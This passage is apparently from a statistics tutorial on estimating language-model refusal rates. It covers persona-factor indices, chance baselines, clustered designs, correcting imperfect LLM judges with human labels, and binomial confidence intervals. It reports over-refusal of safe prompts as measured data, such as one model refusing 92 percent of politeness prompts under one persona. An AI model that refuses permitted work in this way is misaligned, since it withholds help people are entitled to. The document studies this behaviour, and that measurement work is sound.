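It is 0 when every setting has the same rate and 1 when the setting determines the outcome. The denominator is also the probability that two randomly chosen answers differ.

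For example, a factor might have two equally common settings, with refusal rates of 5 and 15 percent. Then p is 0.10, both rates lie 0.05 from it, and the index is 0.05/0.18, or 0.28. The more familiar measure, the share of variance explained, is the variance of the p_x divided by p(1 − p), which here is 0.0025/0.09, or 0.03. The index is ten times as large because it uses the distance from the average, while the variance uses the squared distance. When every rate lies a distance d from the average, the index is 1/(2d) times the share of variance explained, so the ratio grows as the effect shrinks.

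Both numbers are correct, but an index of 0.28 does not mean that the factor explains 28 percent of anything. In *Which modelling choices shape your interpolation map?*, Perchtold, Rohmer and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of index to see how modelling choices change a map of sulphate in groundwater. They warn against reading it as a percentage of explained uncertainty. The values for different factors also need not add up to 1.

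Sociologists call the same quantity the dissimilarity index and use it to compare how two groups are spread over the neighbourhoods of a city. *Resource Sheet Residential Segregation Measures* (2026) defines it as half the sum of |w/W − b/B| over neighbourhoods, where w and b are the numbers of white and Black residents in one neighbourhood and W and B are the totals for the city. If the two groups are refusals and other answers, and the neighbourhoods are prompt settings, each difference becomes the setting's share of all answers times (p_x − p)/(p(1 − p)), and half the sum of the absolute values is the index above. A value of 0.28 therefore means that 28 percent of the refusals would have to move to the other setting for refusals to be spread over the two settings in the same proportions as the other answers.

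Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues give their index values only as a bar chart, but the formula can be applied to the refusal rates they published:

| Factor | Index, all tasks | Share of variance, all tasks | Index, offensiveness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Task | 0.34 | 0.04 | – |
| Persona | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Response format | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.15 |

The order for all tasks matches the paper's. The paper ranked the nine wordings, which the table groups into three formats. Splitting a group cannot lower the index, so the index for wording is at least 0.13, and the gap between third and fourth place may be very small. On the offensiveness task, which produced most of the refusals, format matters about twice as much as persona. The finding that persona matters more than wording is therefore weak, but the finding that the model matters most holds on either measure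 and on the offensiveness task alone.

### How much of the index is chance

An estimated index is almost never 0, even for a factor that does nothing. Random error moves each observed p_x away from p, and taking absolute values stops the errors from cancelling. With n independent answers per setting and no real effect, the typical gap is about 0.8 standard errors, so the index comes out near

0.4 ÷ √(n·p(1 − p))

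With 200 answers per setting and p = 0.1, this value is about 0.09 for a factor with no influence. Getting it below 0.02 at the same p takes about 4,400 answers per setting. For factors with only two settings, the value is about 30 percent lower because each setting's own data make up part of the overall rate.

Segregation researchers know this problem. CensusScope's *Segregation*, a page of indices from the 2000 US census, warns that the index for a small group may be high even when its members are evenly spread, and advises caution for groups of fewer than 1,000 people. In a refusal study, the refusals are usually the small group, so their number matters more than the number of answers.

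In the running example, model A refuses 12 of 100 safe prompts and model B refuses 20, so p is 0.16 and the index for the choice of model is 0.04/0.27, or 0.15. If the two models had the same refusal rate and the labels were independent, the index would still average about 0.08, so about half of the observed value could be noise.

Chance has little effect on the pooled results of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues. Each persona has about 135,000 answers across all models and tasks, and with that many, the formula gives an index of 0.004 from chance alone. Even if the 16 models' answers to one input counted as a single answer, it would give 0.016, a tenth of the persona index in the pooled data. Chance would matter if the index were computed separately for each model. Gemma-2B, for example, refused 0.18 percent of the offensiveness prompts, which is five or six refusals per persona. With so few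 refusals, chance alone would give it a persona index of about 0.16, the same as the real effect in the pooled data.

Shuffling gives a baseline without a formula. The evaluator keeps the refusal labels fixed, reassigns the persona labels at random, recomputes the index and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The average of the shuffled values estimates the index expected by chance, and the share of them at least as large as the observed value estimates how often chance would produce a value that large. When several answers share a text, the evaluator should shuffle persona labels only within that text, which preserves the differences in difficulty between texts.

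Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar check for small samples in *gsaot*, a paper on software for these indices that shares two authors with the refusal study. They add a made-up input unrelated to the outcome and use its index as an irrelevance threshold. In their example, a simulation of insect outbreaks in forests with 2,000 runs, two of the ten inputs had indices of 0.58 and 0.22 for insect density. The other eight had indices from 0.026 to 0.041, and only one of these was above the threshold, by a small margin. They also suggest at least 100 data points per setting when the total is between 100 and 10,000. This is too few for rare refusals, since 100 answers at a refusal rate of 2 percent contain about two refusals. The index of a single made-up input varies by chance, so repeated shuffles give a steadier baseline.

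### Ten versions of one text

The 30,000 inputs on the inference task are ten versions each of 3,000 texts, and a model that refuses a text with one persona may well refuse it with another. The versions of a text are therefore clustered samples, with the same design effect as repeated answers to one prompt. If the correlation between answers to two versions of a text is 0.5, the 30,000 answers from one model give an estimate of its overall refusal rate about as precise as 5,500 independent answers would.

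Sharing texts helps when comparing personas, but only if the analysis adjusts for the text. Subtracting a text's average from each of its ten answers removes whatever the text contributes to all of them, leaving differences due to persona, wording and noise. In a random draw, different personas are paired with somewhat different texts, and any two personas appear together on only about a quarter of the texts. If the evaluator compares the raw averages, the differences between texts add as much noise as they would in two independent samples.

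The regression that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran alongside the index has no such adjustment. It predicts refusal from persona, task, wording and model, with no term for the text, and their description of its 95 percent intervals does not mention clustering. Treating two million answers as independent affects the coefficients differently:

- Tasks use different texts, so a comparison of tasks is a comparison of groups of texts. Each text contributes 160 answers (ten versions to 16 models), and with a correlation of only 0.1 among them the true standard error would be about four times the one that assumes independence. The gap between offensiveness and inference is large enough to survive this.
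- Persona comparisons gain from the shared texts and lose because 16 models answered the same input. If an unlucky pairing of text and persona sets off several models at once, those refusals are not separate pieces of evidence. The net direction is unclear, so a tiny coefficient such as −0.06 for the man persona, marked as significant at the 1 percent level, deserves little trust.
- The models themselves are a sample of 16. Intervals based on the number of answers describe these models, and say little about how a persona would affect the next one.

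Redrawing whole texts, each with all 160 of its answers, would give intervals that allow for the first two problems.

The regression has other weaknesses that more data would not fix. It assigns each wording a single coefficient for all models. All three "must pick one" wordings get coefficients between −1.5 and −2.0, meaning fewer refusals, but Llama2-13B refused more under them. The largest coefficients in the analysis, −19.34 for two Qwen2.5 models, imply odds of refusal about 250 million times lower than for Llama2-13B, and 127,010 answers per model are too few to establish a difference that large. A logistic regression gives such values when a category has no refusals, because the best-fitting coefficient is then minus infinity and the software stops at some large negative number.

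### Have persona effects been overestimated?

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues write in their abstract that "persona effects have been overestimated" and might come from other factors. The published paper keeps that sentence, but the abstract listed under the same title in the proceedings catalogue leaves it out.

The ranking supports only the claim that the choice of model affects whether an answer is a refusal more than the other choices do, when the model, task, persona and wording are all picked at random from the study's lists. Earlier persona studies mostly asked whether a given model treats personas differently, and persona's low rank in a pooled comparison does not settle that. Several of the 16 models almost never refuse, so changing the persona has little effect on them, and they pull the pooled effect towards zero. But Llama2-13B refused 8 percent of prompts on the politeness task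 with the man persona and 92 percent with the Black persona. Its persona index on that task is 0.53, compared with 0.16 in the pooled data.

The comparison with persona-free prompts fits the claim even less well, since Qwen1.5-32B's refusal rate goes from 0 percent without a persona to 17 percent with one. The index does not include this difference because it compares the 15 personas only with one another. It could be exactly 0 even if personas raised refusals sharply, as long as all 15 raised them equally. In the regression, the odds of refusal with the Black persona are about 14 times those with the atheist persona, for the same model, task and wording.

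It is also unclear what the comparison with persona-free prompts measures, because those prompts ask the model to judge a text, while the persona prompts ask it to guess how a member of a group would judge it. A model might refuse to speak for any group, or refuse because the group is Muslim or Black, and these would be different faults. A neutral persona, such as "a person", would separate the effect of being asked to guess from the effect of the group named. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had no such condition, though the able-bodied person and the man come close. On offensiveness, Gemma2-9B refused 0.32 percent of the time with the able-bodied persona and 23.16 percent with the White persona, so for that model the group accounts for nearly all of the effect.

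They also conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable. The Llama and Qwen results agree with this, but the Gemma results do not. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy found that models' refusals of harmful requests still vary with the gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion of the group the request targets. Their question is related but different, because the group is the target of the text rather than its imagined reader.

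### Balancing the draws

Random draws leave some settings with more data than others. On the inference task, the counts per persona ranged from 1,937 for the non-binary person to 2,121 for the atheist, about the spread expected from independent draws averaging 2,000 per persona. This imbalance barely matters, because the standard error with 1,937 answers is only 1.6 percent larger than with 2,000. In a pilot with 300 inputs, an average of 20 per persona, the counts would typically range from about 12 to 28, so balancing them would be worth the effort.

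The bigger gain from a balanced design comes from controlling which settings are used on the same text. An evaluator could give every text all 15 personas and rotate the wordings. If both lists are numbered from 0, text t with persona m gets the wording whose number is the remainder when t + m is divided by 9. Over any nine consecutive texts, each persona is paired with each wording once. With 30,000 inputs, this covers 2,000 texts instead of 3,000. Alternatively, the evaluator could keep 3,000 texts and give each one ten different personas, chosen so that every pair of personas shares the same number of texts.

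Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of inputs and the correlation between two versions of a text is 0.5. Leaving aside the effects of wording, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Design with 30,000 inputs | Difference between two personas | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, raw averages | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Random pairs, adjusted for text | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Ten different personas per text, adjusted for text | 0.68 | 0.41 |
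| All 15 personas on 2,000 texts | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Most of the improvement comes from the adjustment, which needs no new data, so a study that has already drawn its pairs at random can still use it. Balance adds a few percent more. In the last design, it also makes the simple comparison of averages safe, because every persona is paired with exactly the same texts and no adjustment is needed.

Balancing the design does not help to estimate interactions, because a rotation spreads the 30,000 inputs over the 135 pairs as thinly as random draws do, at about 222 each. An evaluator who mainly cares whether a persona's effect depends on the wording should run the full grid on a subset of about 222 texts. This uses the same 30,000 inputs and tests every pair on the same texts, but the estimate of the overall rate rests on only 222 texts, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Shortening the lists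 first may be better still. The three response formats differed far more than most of the phrasings within them, and a grid of 15 personas by three formats has 45 cells instead of 135.

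## Errors in labelling the answers

The standard error of a refusal rate reflects random variation in the sampled prompts and answers, but not the mistakes of the judge that labels the answers. If the judge consistently labels cautious but helpful answers as refusals, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no judge. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of real cases it catches, such as the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of non-cases it passes, here the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. Let p be the true rate and r the rate the judge reports. The judge can flag an answer that is a refusal, which happens with probability p·Se, or one that is not, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − Sp). Adding the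 two gives

r = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose a model refuses 1 percent of safe requests, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are refusals, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 297 of the other 9,900. The judge therefore labels 97 percent of the answers correctly, but the measured refusal rate is 3.9 percent (392 answers), and three quarters of the flagged answers are false alarms. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 4.3 percent, which excludes the true rate. Ten times as many answers would narrow the interval but not bring it closer to 1 percent.

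False positives raise the measured rate and false negatives lower it. They cancel when the true rate p equals (1 − Sp)/[(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)], which is 37.5 percent for this judge. The measured rate is too high when p is below this value and too low when p is above it.

### What happens to a difference between models

Collecting the terms in p gives r = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·p. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models, the first term cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

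r_B − r_A = (Se + Sp − 1)(p_B − p_A)

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. The judge above has a J of 0.92, so if it counts 12 refusals in 100 prompts for model A and 20 in 100 for model B, the best guess at the true gap is 8/0.92, or 8.7 points. If a judge has the same error rates on both models, its errors make a real difference harder to detect but do not create one.

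Unequal labelling errors can make two models look different when they behave the same. Suppose models A and B both refuse 10 percent of the time, and the judge catches 95 percent of the refusals from each. It wrongly labels 3 percent of A's helpful answers as refusals but 11.7 percent of B's, perhaps because B gives warnings before it helps. The judge will then report refusal rates of about 12 percent for A and 20 percent for B.

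*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports errors of this kind on exam questions with known answers. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, Gemma 3 was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The judges' J was 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Recognising a refusal is usually easier than marking a biology answer, so refusal judges should do better.

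High agreement between a model judge and human raters is weak protection against false findings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies with no true difference and ran standard tests on the judges' raw scores. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false finding was highest, by most agreement measures, when agreement with humans was 0.80 to 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it.

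### Two judges on the same answers

Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,040 answers to harmful requests, half from Llama 3.1 8B and half from Qwen 2.5 7B. The Llama judge labelled 86.9 percent of them refusals, and Haiku labelled 80.3 percent refusals. In 2,520 cases only the Llama judge labelled the answer a refusal, and in 203 cases only Haiku did. Larsen suggests that Haiku has a stricter definition of full refusal. This fits the 1,580 of the 2,520 answers that Haiku labelled partial compliance, but it fits less well with the 940 that Haiku labelled full compliance.

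The paper's abstract reports 91.7 percent agreement between the judges and a Cohen's kappa of 0.744 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). The body reports 89.0 percent and 0.62, and recomputing both from the published table of counts confirms the body's figures. The abstract's 91.7 percent is also the share of Llama's refusals that Haiku called refusals, but Larsen does not explain the discrepancy.

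The choice of judge matters more for the comparison of the two models than for the overall rate:

| Refusal rate (%) | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.8 | 81.3 |
| Gap | 7.7 | 2.0 |

If each judge had the same error rates on both models, the gaps would differ only through J, and Haiku's J could be at most 2.0/7.7, or 0.26. Haiku would then be little better than guessing, which is hard to believe when the two judges agree on nine answers in ten. At least one judge's error rates therefore probably differ between the two models. We can't tell which gap is closer to the truth without human labels.

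In Messing's analysis of the AILuminate answers, differences in overall strictness among the three judge models made up 43.8 percent of the variance. Judges disagreeing about particular answers added 16.7 percent, and judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions added 12.4 percent. Collecting more answers would not reduce the variance from strictness. On pairs of chatbot answers, Messing checked how often an interval from one judge and one wording contained the average over three judges and five wordings. Coverage was reasonable with 100 pairs but fell to 78 percent with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around one judge's result. Averaging over the whole panel, with answers rated from 1 to 5, raised agreement with human voters from 67.0 to 72.5 percent, but it cannot remove a mistake that all the judges share.

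Asking the same judge again helps even less. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, reduce random noise efficiently by giving extra calls to the answers whose scores vary most. Their model assumes that a judge's errors on an answer average out to zero, so it leaves out systematic mistakes. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 can make its verdicts more consistent but also more dependent on the wording of the prompt. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the disagreement between repeated calls to Qwen3.6-27B from 0.354 to 0.006, but raised the variation across 48 wordings of the judging prompt from 0.011 to 0.054.

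### Phrase lists, trained classifiers and model judges

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect refusals. An evaluator can search answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot", run a small classifier trained on labelled refusals, or ask a general language model to identify them. Phrase lists take little compute and give repeatable results, but they have to match the application's wording. Ready-made classifiers are convenient but are trained on generic data. A general model handles context better.

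The measured gaps between these methods vary widely. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the researchers labelled answers to XSTest, a set of alarming-sounding safe requests and similar unsafe ones. The classifier WildGuard agreed with their consensus on 96.3 percent of answers, and string matching agreed on 90.0 percent. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested detectors on 200 answers from 32 models. People labelled 94 of the answers as refusals. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of those refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly, and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 106 answers. The SORRY-Bench judge, a model fine-tuned to spot refusals, missed 7 and wrongly flagged 13.

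The fine-tuned judge is clearly better on those 200 answers. Feeding both detectors' error rates into the formula shows that this depends on how common refusals are:

| True refusal rate | Reported by the phrase list | Reported by the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (the 200 answers) | 28.5% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 20.3% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 13.1% |

For a model that rarely refuses, specificity matters most, and the phrase list has higher specificity than the fine-tuned judge. Its estimate is nearly exact when the true rate is 10 percent, but only because its missed refusals and false alarms nearly cancel. If the true rate doubled to 20 percent, the phrase list would report 14.3 percent, capturing only about half of the increase. The fine-tuned judge would capture 80 percent of it. These projections are based on 4 and 13 false alarms, and a detector may raise fewer on answers to plainly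 safe requests.

Detectors can also err differently on different models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared string matching with the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 on versions of Gemma answering XSTest. LlamaGuard-3 usually found fewer false refusals in the fine-tuned versions. In the base model, which had no training to follow instructions, it found a false-refusal rate of 3.2 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for string matching, probably because base models do not refuse in the standard phrases. The measured effect of fine-tuning on false refusals would therefore depend partly on the detector. The paper defends string matching for false refusals because it closely matched the judgements of three annotators. That check used simple test prompts, though, and the indirect refusals in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* are harder to detect.

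### Inverting the formula

Human labels on a small sample can repair the estimate. Suppose a judge labels 2,000 of a model's answers and flags 244, or 12.2 percent. The evaluator draws another 200 answers from the same model at random and has both people and the judge label them:

| | People: refusal | People: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: refusal | 19 | 6 |
| Judge: not a refusal | 1 | 174 |

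The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, solves the formula for the true rate:

1. Estimate the sensitivity from the answers that people called refusals: 19/20 = 95 percent.
2. Estimate the specificity from the rest: 174/180 = 96.7 percent.
3. Compute p̂ = (r̂ + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1) = (0.122 − 0.033)/0.917 = 9.7 percent.

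Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of this estimate. With n answers labelled only by the judge, m₁ human-labelled refusals and m₀ human-labelled non-refusals, it is

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the judge's rate. The other two come from estimating specificity and sensitivity on few answers, and labelling more answers with the judge does not reduce them. Dividing by J² then increases all three terms, and at J = 0.5 it doubles the standard error.

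### Adding the measured error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips sensitivity and specificity and corrects the average directly:

1. Take the judge's rate on the 2,000 answers, 12.2 percent.
2. On the 200 answers with both labels, subtract the people's rate from the judge's: 25/200 − 20/200 = 2.5 points.
3. Subtract this error from the judge's rate, which leaves 9.7 percent.

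The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, as long as the human-labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being measured. Its variance is r(1 − r)/n plus the variance of the judge's error on a single answer divided by the number of human labels. A judge that makes few mistakes adds little to the variance, and the estimate involves no division by J.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the people's rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

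p̂ = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 2,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

Here λ is a weight chosen to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, λ goes to 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels. With λ = 1, the formula reduces to standard prediction-powered inference.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variances for all three methods. For a true rate of 10 percent, 2,000 answers labelled only by the judge and 200 with human labels as well, they yield these standard errors in percentage points:

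| Method | Se 95%, Sp 97% | Se 80%, Sp 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 0.7 (centred on 12.2%) | 1.0 (centred on 26%) |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| PPI++ | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 200 human labels alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Every correction gives a wider interval than the raw rate, but the raw rate's interval is centred in the wrong place. With the good judge, every correction does better than using the human labels alone, but with the mediocre judge, two of them do worse.

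### How many labels a judge is worth

Arawjo expresses this as an effective number of human labels. With PPI++, that number is m/(1 − c²(1 − m/N)), where m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of answers, and c is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. With the good judge in the table, c² is 0.71 and the 200 human labels are as informative as about 570 would be without a judge. With the mediocre judge, c² is 0.17 and they are as informative as about 240. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when c² is at least 0.4 and too poor when it is below 0.2.

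The correlation depends on the behaviour rate as well as the judge. If the true rate were 1 percent instead of 10, the good judge's c² would fall to 0.22, because most of its flags would be false alarms, and 200 labels would be worth about 250. They would also contain only two or so refusals, too few to estimate sensitivity at all. (Judge errors set a floor on any estimate of a very rare behaviour.)

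Lee and colleagues derived a similar condition for the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the judge is equally accurate on positive and negative answers and can label unlimited answers, then at a true rate of 50 percent the correction does better than a plain estimate from the same number of human labels only when sensitivity and specificity both exceed about 85 percent. By the same formula, the threshold is 93 percent at a true rate of 10 percent and 99 percent at 1 percent.

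### Tests of the repairs

In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the judge had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent, and each simulated study had 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the errors happened to cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time. They then estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on a random tenth of the pairs for the correction. The corrected intervals contained the true value 95 to 99 percent of the time. None of the seven judges they examined on this task was good enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an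 easier benchmark.

Chen and colleagues compared the corrections on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 41 to 49 human labels per pair of models. In several cases, the raw rate's 90 percent interval never contained the true value. The corrected intervals all reached about their stated coverage or more, but they were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for plain prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. An interval from the human labels alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so with judges this weak (J was between 0.14 and 0.46), even the best correction did not give a narrower interval.

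One advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that it uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which may stay the same when the share of refusals changes, whereas the average error does not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this with a human-labelled sample whose share of correct answers differed from that of the answers under test. The bias of Rogan-Gladen stayed below 0.7 points. The paper's own method, which learns to convert judge scores into human labels and is otherwise more precise, was off by up to 14 points.

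Measuring the judge's errors on one model and reusing them for another halves the labelling but can produce a false gap between the models. In Fiedler's test on the exam questions, Gemma's true lead in biology was 4.8 points, but the reused correction put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. Both estimates were further from the truth than those with no correction. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for each model gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but overestimated the lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points, and one of its two intervals missed the true value. In mathematics, its intervals contained the true gap. Fiedler advises reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. These can serve only as warnings, because in mathematics the reused correction produced a false gap even though the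 difference in J was compatible with zero.

With only 100 answers from each of two models, it is simpler to have people read all 200, which takes under three and a half hours at a minute each and needs no correction. But human annotators can disagree, as the two in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* did on 9.5 percent of answers. The evaluator should decide in advance how to label partly helpful answers, and should not tell the annotators which model wrote each answer.

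## Uncertainty about one rate from few samples

Model A refused 12 of 100 safe prompts, but a model with a true rate of 10 or 15 percent could easily produce the same count. The usual way to express this uncertainty is the textbook interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For model A the standard error is 3.2 points, so the interval runs from 5.6 to 18.4 percent. This is roughly right, but the same formula gives absurd results with smaller counts. The intervals below assume independent labels.

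### Where the textbook interval fails

If a model refuses none of 100 prompts, the textbook interval runs from 0 to 0. If it refuses 2, the interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7 percent, although no rate can be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed textbook intervals for real models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem maths competition, and found both faults.

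This happens because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, while the actual size of the random error depends on the true rate. A sample that happens to contain few refusals therefore gives both an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small. For example, a true rate of 19 percent lies outside model A's interval, but at that rate the standard error would be 3.9 points, so 12 refusals would be only 1.8 standard errors below expectation, which is not unusual. A true rate of 6 percent lies inside the interval, but 12 refusals would then be 2.5 standard errors above expectation.

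Coverage is worst at low rates. If a model's true refusal rate is 2 percent, 13 percent of studies with 100 prompts will contain no refusals, and their intervals will have zero width. Coverage is then 87 percent instead of the nominal 95.

A larger sample does not reliably bring the coverage of a nominal 95 percent interval closer to 95 percent. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the interval's exact coverage for many rates and sample sizes. At a true rate of 20 percent, coverage is 94.6 percent with 30 samples and 92.8 percent with 98. With 100 samples, it is 95.2 percent at a true rate of 10.6 percent but 91.1 percent at 10.7 percent. Coverage drops because the interval for six events in 100 has an upper limit of 10.65 percent, so it includes the lower rate but not the higher one. Six events occur in about 4 percent of studies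 at these rates.

When the true rate is 0.5 percent, the 95 percent Wald interval has 94.5 percent coverage with 591 samples but 79.2 percent with 592. Textbooks often recommend using the interval only when the expected numbers of events and non-events are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues showed that even in very large samples, coverage can be as low as 87.5 percent under the first rule and 92.6 percent under the second.

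### Wilson: give each candidate rate its own standard error

The interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 applies the check from the example above to every possible rate. It keeps each rate p for which the observed p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that p itself implies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

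centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

For model A, z²/n is 0.0384. The centre is (0.12 + 0.0192)/1.0384, or 13.4 percent, and the half-width is 6.4 points, so the interval runs from 7.0 to 19.8 percent. The centre equals the refusal rate after adding about 1.92 refusals and 1.92 other answers to the data, which pulls it towards 50 percent. The term z²/4n² keeps the width above zero when p̂ is 0 or 1.

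The Wilson interval has better coverage than the textbook interval and is barely wider. Model A's Wilson interval is 12.8 points wide and its textbook interval is 12.7. Brown and colleagues found that the two have nearly identical average widths at sample sizes from 10 to 40, so the better coverage comes mainly from where the interval is placed.

Wilson intervals can have low coverage at very low rates. After one event in 100 samples, the lower limit is 0.18 percent. If the true rate is just below that, about 16 percent of studies will have at least one event and an interval that misses the true rate, so coverage drops to about 84 percent. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the lower limit after one event with 0.051/n, which is 0.05 percent here.

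A simplified version, the Agresti-Coull interval, adds two events and two non-events to the data and then applies the textbook formula. It gives 6.9 to 20.0 percent for model A. With no refusals in 100, its lower limit still falls below zero.

### Clopper-Pearson: guarantee the coverage

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of each count instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit L is the rate at which a count of x or more would have a probability of only 2.5 percent, and its upper limit U is the rate at which a count of x or fewer would:

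Σ (k from x to n) C(n,k) Lᵏ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Σ (k from 0 to x) C(n,k) Uᵏ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 12 refusals in 100, the limits are 6.4 and 20.0 percent.

The interval misses the true rate on either side only if the count falls in a tail with a probability of at most 2.5 percent, so coverage is never below 95 percent. Because counts are whole numbers, each tail's probability is usually less than 2.5 percent, so coverage is usually above 95 percent and the interval is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless guaranteed coverage is required. In this example, it is 7 percent wider than Wilson's interval, a moderate loss of precision that is about the same as discarding 12 of the 100 answers.

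### The Beta posterior: start from a prior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the rate before seeing any data. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, which is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. The result, the posterior, is a standard curve called a Beta distribution:

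p given the data ~ Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1)

Cutting 2.5 percent of the probability off each end of the posterior leaves a 95 percent credible interval. For model A the posterior is Beta(13, 89), with a mean of 12.7 percent and an interval from 7.0 to 19.8 percent. The Wilson interval has the same limits to one decimal place, but only the credible interval allows us to say that, given the prior, the rate has a 95 percent probability of lying between them.

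The prior matters when data are few. An evaluator who expected a rate near 5 percent, as confidently as if they had already seen 40 answers, could use a Beta(2, 38) prior, which would give model A an interval of 5.6 to 15.5 percent. This interval is narrower because the prior adds information, and it is better only if that information is right. A common alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which has half the weight of the uniform prior and gives 6.7 to 19.4 percent.

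Here are the results for four counts out of 100, in percent:

| Interval | 12 refusals | 20 refusals | 2 refusals | 0 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 5.6 to 18.4 | 12.2 to 27.8 | −0.7 to 4.7 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 7.0 to 19.8 | 13.3 to 28.9 | 0.6 to 7.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.4 to 20.0 | 12.7 to 29.2 | 0.2 to 7.0 | 0 to 3.6 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 7.0 to 19.8 | 13.4 to 28.9 | 0.6 to 7.0 | 0.03 to 3.6 |

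The intervals for 12 and 20 refusals overlap, but determining whether models A and B differ requires an interval for the difference itself.

### When nothing happens

If the true refusal rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no refusals are seen, setting this equal to 0.025 and solving for p gives the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 3.6 percent for n = 100.

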